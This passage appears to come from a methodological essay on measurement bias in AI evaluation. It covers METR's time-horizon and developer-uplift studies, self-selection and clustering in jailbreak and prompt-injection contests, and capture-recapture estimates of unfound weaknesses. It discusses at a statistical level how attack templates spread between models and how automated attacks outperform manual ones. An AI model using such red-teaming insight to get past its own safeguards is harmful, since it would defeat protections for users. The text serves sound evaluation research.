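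That corrects the denominator but doesn't make the two models comparable. If time is measured from each model's arrival, the attackers are already practised on B's first day, whereas they were beginners on A's. If it is measured from the start of the contest, A has mostly its harder scenarios left by day 11, while B still has its easy ones. For a fair comparison, an organiser could release new scenarios for both models on the day B arrives and compare only those.

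### METR's human completion times

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, pays people to attempt its tasks, but some still quit. It rates models by their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms, which gives very slow runs less influence.) If nobody succeeded, a researcher estimated the length.

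Leaving out failures hardly matters for tasks that take less than a minute, because 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. For the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts, but an appendix to the same paper gives about 460 attempts, so the share without a usable success was either 49% or 38%. The success rate on the longest tasks was often below 50%, and in those cases the worst-case bounds put no upper limit on the median time.

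The people who quit were probably not a random selection, because the pay gave people a reason to leave tasks that were going badly. METR paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged people to make a quick guess or give up early, and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates the resulting bias with an example based on HCAST, the collection that most of the longer tasks came from. The contributor explains that attempts mostly ended at eight hours, and imagines two tasks, one equally likely to take any time from 1 to 10 hours and the other any time from 1 to 100. The successful times would look the same for both tasks, with an average of 4.5 hours, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5. The failure rates would differ, at 22% for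 the first task and 93% for the second.

METR's data suggest how large the bias is on a more realistic task. In March 2026, METR estimated from repeated successful attempts that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. With that much spread, a task that typically takes eight hours would be rated at only about 4.3 hours if everyone worked until they finished or reached an eight-hour limit, and METR dropped those who had not finished. A two-hour task with the same limit would be rated at 1.9 hours, so the bias mostly affects long tasks. Both estimates are probably too high, because some people quit before the limit and because times from successful attempts vary less than times from all attempts would.

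Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successes. One is that estimating how the chance of success on each task grows with time would take too many attempts. This is fair, since METR had roughly four successes per task, and the example of ten invented participants shows how little we can learn from a survival curve with only four successes.

The other reason is that many people failed because they lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted, none of which applies to AI models. This seems a weaker argument for dropping the attempts. If someone gets bored after three hours, survival analysis records only that the task takes this person more than three hours, which is true. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors explained in a post for METR that treating failures this way would increase the measured task lengths.

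Lack of expertise is a harder case. If a task's length is meant to be the time a person with the right expertise needs, METR can reasonably exclude people without that expertise, but it should exclude their successes too. A wrong answer is a competing event, because submitting one ends the attempt and rules out a later success. To analyse the failures properly, an evaluator needs to know how each one ended.

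Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people themselves, using the same method as for models. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. Like the 40% in the example of ten people, it describes what these contractors did under that scheme but is a poor measure of what they could have done. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that models should nevertheless be compared with these imperfect human success rates, instead of with a fixed 50% at every task length.

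### What the failures change

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in November 2026, taking failed attempts into account. The tasks turned out to take people longer than METR had rated them, so the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, the time it takes for the best models' horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

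It makes sense that the doubling time is so stable. If every task is 40% longer than METR thought, every model's horizon rises by 40% and the slope of the trend doesn't change. Even an uneven error has little effect over a long enough period. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is almost 12 doublings. Raising only o3's horizon by 47% would add about half a doubling and shorten the average doubling time by roughly 5%.

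The same half doubling matters much more over a short period. In a January post, the METR author passes on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so a systematic error in their lengths could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not settle. If so, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

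A rise of 28% to 47% brings forward the date when models reach a particular horizon by about a third to a half of a doubling. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months, which makes the shift two and a half to four months. According to the January post for METR, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared, or one doubling every three and a half months. At that rate, the shift would be half as long. By March 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When a person gives up on a task of that length after eight hours, the attempt shows only that the task takes longer than eight hours.

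METR also points out in its March analysis that the longest ratings in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, which is the winner's curse again. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. If the two corrections could be multiplied, they would roughly cancel. That is a reason to doubt the exact horizons, but the failures still matter because the corrections affect different tasks and need not cancel for the next model.

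The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for AI. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A 40% error in the human times likewise corresponds to different amounts of AI progress at different points on the scale.

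Survival curves can also describe how AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* takes its title from the simplest case, a constant hazard. If a model had the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would take, its success rate would halve with each fixed increase in task length. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% ones, so a constant hazard doesn't fit their results. A hazard that falls with length fits better, as one would expect if tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and the model fails early on the hard ones. In its March analysis, METR tried a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall, and found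 that it predicted unseen results about as well as the usual logistic curve.

### How long experts need to break a model

The same methods apply when evaluators pay experts to attack a model and record how many hours pass before the first jailbreak. That time is often more useful than a contest's success rate because the evaluator chooses the experts and knows how long they worked, but it usually comes from a single observation.

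Suppose a team needs half an hour to break one model and ten hours to break its successor. The successor looks 20 times as resistant. But even if both models had the same constant hazard, one break time would be at least 20 times the other in about 10% of such comparisons. A convincing comparison would need several teams working separately, or several jailbreaks per model.

A model that nobody breaks gives a censored time. If experts spend 40 hours on it without success, and the hazard is constant, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the average time to a break is more than about 13 hours, but not that it is more than 40.

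The number of experts matters too, even when the total hours are the same. Suppose half of all experts have a 20% chance of breaking a model in any given hour, and the other half have a 1% chance. One randomly chosen expert working for ten hours has a 49% chance of success. Ten randomly chosen experts working for one hour each have a 67% chance that at least one of them succeeds, because the group is likely to include several strong ones. Learning would favour the single expert, who has time to build on earlier failures. An evaluator who reports "ten expert hours" therefore also needs to report how many experts worked them.

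## Who volunteers, and how a few participants dominate the data

The last example assumed that half of the experts were strong. In an open contest, the mix depends on who signs up. People sign up because they are skilled, have time to spare or want the prize, and some of these reasons also affect how well they do. This is *self-selection*, and a formula published in 2018 shows how much error it can cause.

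### What a small correlation costs

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, considers a population of N people, n of whom are in the data. The difference between the average in the data and the average in the population is exactly

error = ρ · √((N − n) / n) · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data (1 or 0) and the outcome. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample as long as the outcomes are recorded correctly. Random sampling keeps ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N, but nothing keeps it small when people choose whether to participate.

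Suppose 50,000 people might attack a model, 10% of them would succeed in a standard test, and 500 volunteer. Then σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, and the middle term is √(49,500/500), or 9.95. With a correlation of 0.05, the error is 0.05 × 9.95 × 0.3, or about 15 percentage points, so the volunteers' success rate would be about 25%.

With a correlation of only 0.05 between being able to break the model and entering the contest, 125 of the 5,000 people who can break it enter, as do 375 of the 45,000 who can't. The able people are therefore three times as likely to enter, which doesn't seem extreme for a contest with prizes.

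Meng also calculates the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ [n / (N − n)] · (1/ρ²)

In the example this is 400/99, or about four. The organiser would have done as well by testing four people drawn at random.

A bigger contest would not correct this bias. If 5,000 people entered and the able ones were still three times as likely to enter, the success rate would still be 25% and the data would still be only as accurate as a random sample of four. But the ordinary 95% confidence interval would shrink from 21%–29% to 24%–26%. The larger sample would make us more confident in the same wrong estimate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

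The correlation ρ is hard to reason about because its possible range depends on the size of the pool. If the pool in the example were five million people, ρ could not exceed 0.03 even if all 500 volunteers could break the model. An organiser can usually make a better guess at the bias by considering how much more likely people who can break the model are to enter than people who can't.

She can't estimate either quantity from the contest's own data, which contain nobody who stayed away. Pollsters can at least compare their surveys with the election result. Meng used the 2016 US election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*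 (2021) applies the same identity to vaccination surveys, whose error can be measured against official counts. No such count exists for the people who never entered a red-teaming contest.

Pooled success rates also weight people by how many attempts they make. Meng's weighted version of the identity covers this case and becomes

error = (correlation between attempts made and chance of success) · (standard deviation of attempts / average attempts) · (standard deviation of the chance of success)

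People who don't take part count as making zero attempts. In the earlier invented contest, where a skilled fifth of the population made 70% of the attempts, the first two terms are 1 and 1.25, and the third is 3.2 percentage points. Their product is 4 percentage points, the difference between the contest's 7.6% and the true 3.6%.

### Developers who would not work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest documented case of self-selection in AI measurement, METR's second study of software developers. In the first study, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began the second study in August 2025 with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks.

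Developers submitted descriptions of tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but developers had already decided whether to join and what to submit.

By late 2025, many developers did not want to give up AI for half of their work. More declined to take part than before, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR they were holding back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, because being assigned to do them without AI would have been too painful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause. That is plausible given what developers said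 in interviews, but pay and expectations changed together, so their effects can't be separated in the data.

In the new estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR believes that both estimates probably understate the speed-up, because the people and tasks missing from the data are those for which developers expected AI to help most. If the new developers withheld a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time those took, the average reduction for that group would be 13% instead of 4%.

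This argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. METR's first study gives some reason to doubt this, since it found that developers' estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable. If their expectations were unrelated to the real effect, withholding tasks would cause no bias. But a 20-hour task that AI can do in two hours is hard to misjudge, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, although its size is unknown.

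Some selection also happened after the random assignment. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If they mostly abandoned the long ones, the no-AI tasks they finished were shorter on average than those assigned, which would again understate the speed-up. Survival analysis could help correct for the abandoned tasks if METR knew how long developers had worked on them before giving up, but it can't account for tasks that developers never submitted.

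METR proposes six options. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the conditions. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop participants from withholding the tasks that suit AI best. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but this would make people even more reluctant to join and require more participants for the same precision. The other three options are observing how developers use AI in ordinary work, surveying them, and testing AI agents on tasks without people.

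These alternatives have their own selection problems. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but they record people's opinions instead of measuring how long the work takes.

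The fixed-task design looks more promising. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason to refuse. However, the pilot measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, not the gain from using AI at all.

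### Drop-out and automation on two platforms

A contest's published success rates can leave out people who tried and failed. In the ten-day contest that Bozdemir and colleagues describe, 504 people registered, but only the 217 who solved at least one challenge were counted as "active". This definition nearly guarantees a high success rate on the introductory challenge, which was reported as 98%. If all 287 of the others had tried that challenge and failed, the success rate among those who tried would have been 42%. The published counts don't show how many of them tried.

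The success rate on the final challenge was 34% among all active players and 44% among the 170 who started it. The higher figure leaves out 47 active players who never started the final challenge, all of whom had solved fewer than ten of the 11 challenges. Another 46 players who had solved fewer than ten did start it, and only one succeeded. If the 47 had tried and done no better, the success rate among all active players would have been about 35%.

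*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyses data from Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode, which stayed open much longer. Over 400 days, 1,674 people made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. The mean was 128 attempts per person, but the median was 18, and one person made 37,698, or 18% of the total. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, and 41% of users never solved a challenge.

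The paper's main finding is that automated attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for manual ones, although only 5.2% of users automated. These percentages describe pairs of one user and one challenge. Of about 6,630 such pairs, 347 (5.2%) involved automation. The paper also reports averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, which would imply far more attempts than people made. If these are averages per pair, they match the total almost exactly, and automated pairs account for about 164,000 attempts, or 77% of the total. A success rate per attempt on this platform would therefore mostly describe programs run by a small minority of users.

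Mulla and colleagues point out that people have more reason to automate when a challenge is hard, so automated and manual users may have attempted different challenges. Based on their results for each challenge, manual users' success rate would have been about 48% if they had attempted the same mix as automated users, almost the same as their actual rate. The mix of challenges therefore doesn't explain why automated users succeeded more often.

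Skill and persistence might still explain why automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones. People who can write an attack program probably know more about the subject. The classification also tends to place persistent users in the automated group, because a user-challenge pair counts as automated if any of its sessions was, and the initial rules labelled sessions of up to ten requests as manual. Someone who gave up after five attempts therefore lowered the manual success rate, while someone who kept returning had more chances both to succeed and to try automation. Mulla and colleagues call the low use of automation an untapped opportunity, but that assumes manual users would have done as well as the automators if they had switched. The platform could test this by offering a ready-made attack program to a random half of new users.

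### Many attempts from few people

Attempts by the same person tend to be similar because they depend on that person's skill and ideas, which statisticians call *clustering*. Ordinary confidence intervals are calculated as if every attempt were independent, so they are too narrow even if the participants are representative of the target population.

The *design effect* measures the loss. If everyone makes m attempts, and r is the correlation between two attempts by the same person, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor of

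1 + (m − 1) · r

and the confidence interval widens by the square root of this. In Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, m averaged 585. With r = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 584 × 0.01, or 6.8, and intervals should be 2.6 times as wide. The contest's 271,588 attempts would then carry as much information as about 40,000 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.01 is modest. At the contest's overall success rate of 3.2%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of less than two percentage points in personal success rates. In the invented contest where a fifth of people succeed in 10% of attempts and the rest in 2%, the correlation is about 0.03.

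When some people make many more attempts than others, m has to be larger than the plain average. It should be the sum of the squares of each person's number of attempts, divided by the total number of attempts. This equals the number of attempts made by the person behind each attempt, averaged over all attempts. On Crucible, the plain average is 128, but the most active user alone brings m to at least 6,600. With r = 0.01, intervals should be at least eight times as wide, compared with only 1.5 times if m were the plain average.

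Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. They grouped near-identical successful attacks that worked across several scenarios, and found that each of the four most widely applicable groups came from a single person. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not taken part, attack success rates for several models might have been noticeably lower.

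Their confidence intervals don't account for this. The widths match what the ordinary formula gives for about 90,000 independent attempts on agents that use software tools, 38,000 on agents that operate a computer and 85,000 on coding agents. The table shows how the intervals change under two assumptions about the participants. The last column assumes that 30 people make 60% of the attempts.

| Type of agent | Success rate | Published interval | r = 0.01, equal numbers of attempts | r = 0.03, unequal numbers |
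|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% | 4.58–5.06% | 4.00–5.64% |
| Operating a computer | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% | 2.89–3.37% | 2.45–3.81% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% | 2.33–2.69% | 1.91–3.11% |

The calculation assumes that all 464 people attacked every type of agent. If fewer did, each person made more attempts and the intervals should be even wider. In the last column, the difference between coding agents and agents that operate a computer could be due to chance, although the published intervals make it look certain.

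Comparisons between models may be more reliable. Dziemian and colleagues report that 130 to 160 people attacked most models, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher or lower success rates. They conclude that the differences in success rate reflect the models rather than uneven attention. However, similar numbers of people don't guarantee similar skill or effort. Comparing each participant's success rate on one model with the same participant's rate on another would be more convincing, because most of the difference in skill would cancel out.

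### What an organiser can repair

Clustering is the easier problem. The organiser can use a *participant-level bootstrap*. A computer draws 464 participants at random from the 464 in the log, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the attempts of each person drawn, recalculates the success rate, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates is the 95% confidence interval. This method doesn't require an estimate of r, and it allows for unequal numbers of attempts.

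Bootstrap resampling of participants works poorly when one person dominates, because that person is missing from about 37% of the draws and appears twice or more in another 26%. In that case, the organiser should also report the result without that person. On Crucible, leaving out the most active user could raise the success rate per attempt from 1.97% to almost 2.4%, if nearly all of that user's attempts failed. An ordinary confidence interval around 1.97% would extend only 0.06 percentage points on either side.

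Resampling cannot account for people who never entered, so the organiser needs extra information or assumptions about them. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods that survey statisticians use, which weight the volunteers, model the outcome, or do both.

*Weighting* would have recovered the 3.6% in the earlier invented contest. Suppose the 500 volunteers come from a pool of 50,000, of whom 10% are security professionals. If 300 of the volunteers are professionals, of whom 37% succeed, and the other 200 are not, of whom 7% succeed, the unweighted success rate is 25%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool gives the correct rate, 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 7% = 10%.

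Weighting works only if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. The same 25% success rate could come from 150 professionals who succeeded 60% of the time and 350 others who succeeded 10% of the time, because the most able people in both groups were the most eager to enter. Weighting would then give 15%, which is still five points too high, and no one could detect the error from the log.

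Weighting also reduces precision. In the first version of the example, the 200 non-professionals count for 90% of the result, so the 500 volunteers give only as much precision as about 245 equally weighted ones. Meng shows that unequal weights also increase the error from self-selection unless they reduce the correlation enough, which here means by at least 30%. He doubts that weighting can ever bring the correlation down to the level of a random sample when nobody fully understands why people took part.

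The second approach predicts the outcome from people's characteristics, such as experience and earlier scores, and then averages the predictions over the whole pool. It assumes that a non-volunteer would do as well as a volunteer with the same characteristics. *Doubly robust* methods combine this with weighting and give a sound answer if either the weights or the predictions are right. All of these methods require information about the makeup of the pool. Survey statisticians can get this from a census, but there is no census of potential attackers, so an organiser may have to settle for a smaller pool that she can describe, such as the platform's registered users.

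A *selection model* is meant to adjust for differences that the organiser can't observe. It has one equation for whether a person enters and another for how well they do, and the unexplained parts of the two can be correlated. To estimate that correlation credibly, the organiser needs a variable that affects whether people enter but not how well they do. Without one, the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the distribution of the unexplained parts, which she can't check.

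Randomising pay could help estimate how people who don't volunteer would perform. Suppose an organiser offers $50 an hour to a random half of a list and $150 to the other half. At $50, 20% accept and 25% of them succeed. At $150, 40% accept and 19% of them succeed. If everyone who accepts the low offer would also accept the high one, and pay doesn't affect effort, the extra people drawn by the higher pay had a success rate of 13%, so they were weaker than those who would work for $50. If the 60% who would refuse both offers would do no better than that 13%, the success rate for the whole list is between 7.6% and 15.4%. METR's pay cut can't be used for this estimate, because the lower rate applied to everyone in a later study with newer AI tools.

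The most reliable remedy is to choose people at random and pay them enough that nearly all accept. If an organiser invites 100 people, 90 take part and nine succeed, the success rate for all 100 would be between 9% and 19%, whatever the missing ten would have done. Sampling error adds several points on each side. If 500 people volunteer from a pool of 50,000 and 125 succeed, the same calculation gives a range of 0.25% to over 99%. Such bounds are therefore useful for a small invited panel but nearly useless for an open contest. An organiser can run both, using the contest to find weaknesses and the panel to estimate how many people could exploit them.

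### When expert volunteers are the right people

Most evaluators worry about people with the skill and motivation to break a model, not about how often a randomly chosen adult could do it, and an open contest attracts many of these skilled people. Meng stresses that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another. In the first version of the weighting example, an organiser who wanted to know about professionals could use the professionals' 37% without adjusting it.

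A researcher has to define the experts before seeing their results, for instance by their jobs or their scores in earlier contests. If she instead defines them as the people who succeeded in this contest, she repeats the problem with Bozdemir and colleagues' active players, and the success rate will be high regardless of the model.

Recruiting experts also does not prevent selection bias if some experts stay away for reasons connected with the outcome. METR's developers had a median of ten years' experience and were the kind of people it wanted to study, but those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to be missing. In a red-teaming contest, an expert who already has an attack worth more than the prize has a good reason not to enter. If such experts stay out, the contest would make the model look safer against experts than it is.

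It can even be appropriate for a few prolific participants to dominate the data. If a few automated attackers make most of the attacks on a company's systems, the company may want a success rate in which such attackers account for most of the attempts. But the estimate then depends on how a few contestants happened to behave, so the confidence interval has to be wide enough to allow for the different results that other contestants might have produced.

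## What participants choose to attack, and what they leave unfound

Even a perfectly representative group of attackers could produce misleading figures, because they would spend their time unevenly and leave some weaknesses unfound. Psychologists and field ecologists have worked on these problems. The psychologist Egon Brunswik wanted experiments to sample from the natural surroundings in which people perceive and decide, which he called the "ecology". Field ecologists often count plants and animals from the records of volunteers who go wherever they like, and they have ways of estimating what the volunteers missed.

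### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik complained in the 1940s and 1950s that psychologists sampled people carefully but then tested them all in one or two artificial situations. A study that tests fifty people in one situation has still sampled only one situation. His alternative, *representative design*, draws the situations from the conditions the researcher wants to generalise to. To study how well people judge size, he had an experimenter accompany a student through her ordinary day, stop her at irregular moments and ask her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

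The organisers of a red-teaming contest choose which situations to include when they write the scenarios, and the participants then choose how often to attack each one. The 2026 indirect prompt injection contest had more than twice as many scenarios for software tools as for operating a computer, and nothing suggests that companies use agents in those proportions. Dziemian and colleagues plan a more even mix and more scenarios built from real transcripts. Prizes influence the participants' choices. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the 2025 contest paid for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break something. Paying for total successes rewards participants for accumulating them on easy targets.

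Free choice of targets only partly reflects how criminals behave. Criminals also pick the weakest target, so assigning goals at random would be unrealistic if the estimand is the damage done by attackers who can go after anything. But criminals choose by what a success is worth to them, not by a contest's scoring rules, and they often have to attack whichever model the victim uses.

If the evaluator can state the target distribution, she can reweight the results towards it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, multiply each test result by

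(share of this task in real use) / (share of this task in testing)

so a task that makes up 30% of real use and 10% of the tests counts three times. The method requires these ratios to be known and to have an upper limit. In an open contest, the organiser can calculate the testing shares from the log afterwards, but a goal that nobody attempted would need an infinite weight. She can avoid this by design. If she draws the model and goal for half of all attempts at random from the target distribution, and lets participants choose freely for the other half, no weight can exceed two.

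### How effort can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, model A is harder to break than model B on both kinds of task.

| | Success rate, tool use | Success rate, coding | Share of attempts on tool use | Pooled rate | Rate with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 2% | 80% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Model B | 6% | 3% | 20% | 3.6% | 4.5% |

Model A still has the higher pooled rate because most of the attempts participants made on it were at the easier kind of task. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Weighting the kinds of task the same way for both models restores the correct order, whatever the weights are.

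A milder version of this affects the top of the 2026 ranking. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, but only Gemini faced the computer-use scenarios, where the rate was 16.2%. If a fifth of the attempts on Gemini were at those scenarios, its rate on the others was about 6.6%, which is 1.4 times Kimi's rate instead of 1.8 times. Dziemian and colleagues also say that Gemini would still rank worst without computer use, but by much less. A table of attempts and successes for every model and scenario would let readers correct for uneven effort within each kind of task too.

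### The case for the 2026 ranking

The organisers listed the models under random false names, which spread participants who never used the menu across the models at random. Other participants could still leave a model once it proved hard to break, or stay with one that kept failing.

Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless argue that the ranking reflects the models, partly because similar numbers of people attacked most of them and the ranking stayed much the same throughout the contest.

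Neither point is strong. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so most of the people who attacked a given model may have made only a few attempts. Models with similar numbers of participants also received different numbers of attempts, with 19,600 on Gemini and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. We would expect a stable order if the models really differ, but a steady bias would also produce one.

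The reruns of saved attacks are better evidence, because participants no longer chose the targets. The Claude models were again the hardest to break, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models. But Gemini was no longer the weakest: the saved attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. Gemini did better than these two even though more of the saved attacks were originally made against it than against any other model, which should have put it at a disadvantage. The contest seems to have identified the strongest models correctly, but its evidence that Gemini was the weakest is much less reliable.

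Participants also carried strategies from one model to another. The 44 saved attacks that beat Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that beat Qwen never worked on Opus. The attack success rate against a model therefore depends partly on which other models are in the contest and what people learn from them. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped mid-contest, around the time participants discovered widely usable templates.

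When a model joins late, participants already have attack templates to use against it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3, a late entrant in 2025. The rate against GPT-5.1, the late entrant in 2026, may be inflated for the same reason.

### Counting effort as field ecologists do

Ecologists divide the number of animals seen by the effort spent looking, so that a longer search doesn't make a place seem richer in wildlife. Fifty herons in ten hours is five an hour, while 30 in two hours is 15 an hour. A contest could use a similar *effort-standardised rate*, with effort measured in attempts or hours. Attempts are easier to count, but one may take ten seconds and another an afternoon.

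*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses server logs to estimate how many hours participants spent in a long red-teaming programme. The method divides time into equal intervals and counts a person as active in any interval with at least one query. The estimate depends heavily on the interval length. Someone who sends queries at 10:02, 10:04 and 10:31 is counted as working for 20 minutes if the intervals last ten minutes, and for an hour if they last 30. The researchers picked the length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, though they warn that people may have overstated their hours.

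The number of different things participants find doesn't grow in proportion to their effort, so comparing these numbers takes a further step. Ecologists randomly cut the larger sample to the size of the smaller one, which they call *rarefaction*. In the 2026 contest, participants broke Gemini in 24 more scenarios than Opus, but they made 63% more attempts on it. Cutting Gemini's attempts to 12,000 to match Opus would keep 61% of them. A scenario with a single success would then have a 39% chance of looking unbroken, and one with nine successes a 0.02% chance. The organisers saved up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, and for Gemini they saved 344 out of a possible 369, so participants must have broken it repeatedly in nearly every scenario. Unequal effort therefore explains almost none of the gap between the two models.

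A good field record includes both the observer's effort and whether the list is complete. On eBird, a website run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, birdwatchers record how long they watched and how far they travelled, and can mark a checklist as *complete* if it includes every species they could identify. A complete checklist without herons is evidence that herons were scarce, whereas if people list only the birds they find interesting, a missing heron could just mean that nobody bothered to write it down.

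Recording only participants' submissions, rather than all their attempts, is like listing only the interesting birds seen on an outing instead of completing a full checklist. Even complete checklists don't correct for where birdwatchers go, and they prefer nature reserves and places near home. Analysts often deal with this by keeping only one checklist per grid square per week, so that a popular pond doesn't dominate the map. An organiser could similarly keep one randomly chosen session for each combination of participant, model and scenario.

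### Estimating what two teams both missed

None of this shows how many weaknesses participants missed. *Capture-recapture* can estimate that number if two teams search separately. Ecologists use the method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses and another finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all weaknesses too, there must be

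40 × 30 / 12 = 100

in total. The teams have found 58 different ones between them, which leaves 42. With counts this small, statisticians prefer a correction by Chapman, 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, which gives about 97. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65 to 129, so the teams may have missed as few as seven or as many as 71.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. Contests violate both assumptions. If the second team gets tips from the first and the overlap rises to 20, the estimate falls to 60. If a prize for new finds makes the second team avoid what the first has reported and the overlap falls to 6, the estimate rises to 200.

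The estimate is also too low when some weaknesses are easier to find than others, even if the teams don't share what they find. Suppose there are 100 weaknesses, and two teams each find 70% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 40, and 25 of those are found by both, almost all of them easy. The estimate is then 40 × 40 / 25, or 64, which is only nine more than the 55 the teams found between them.

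These failures can't be detected from the estimate itself. Theodoro (2026) shows this in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which uses several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions none of them caught. When the logs lost records independently in a simulation, 95% of the intervals contained the true number. When the logs lost a fifth more records of the actions that one of them could not record, only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, although they were barely wider.

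The method worked on real software when the sources missed different things. Theodoro combined the agents' activity logs with a record of what had changed in their environment by the end, and the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. With two activity logs alone, which tended to fail together, the interval contained the true count in 10. By the same reasoning, an organiser might learn more by comparing people's finds with an automated attacker's than by comparing two groups of people who read the same forums.

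An analyst would also have to decide when two finds count as the same weakness. When Theodoro matched records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 95% to 40% on one set of tasks. Contest analysts have no exact identifiers for weaknesses. The 2025 and 2026 papers both group attacks by text similarity, but the first requires a similarity above 0.9 and the second above 0.8.

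### Finds that appear once or twice

Other estimators need only one list, as long as it shows how often each type of weakness turned up. Suppose a contest finds 60 types, of which 20 appeared once and 10 appeared twice. The statistician Anne Chao's estimate of the total is

60 + 20² / (2 × 10) = 80

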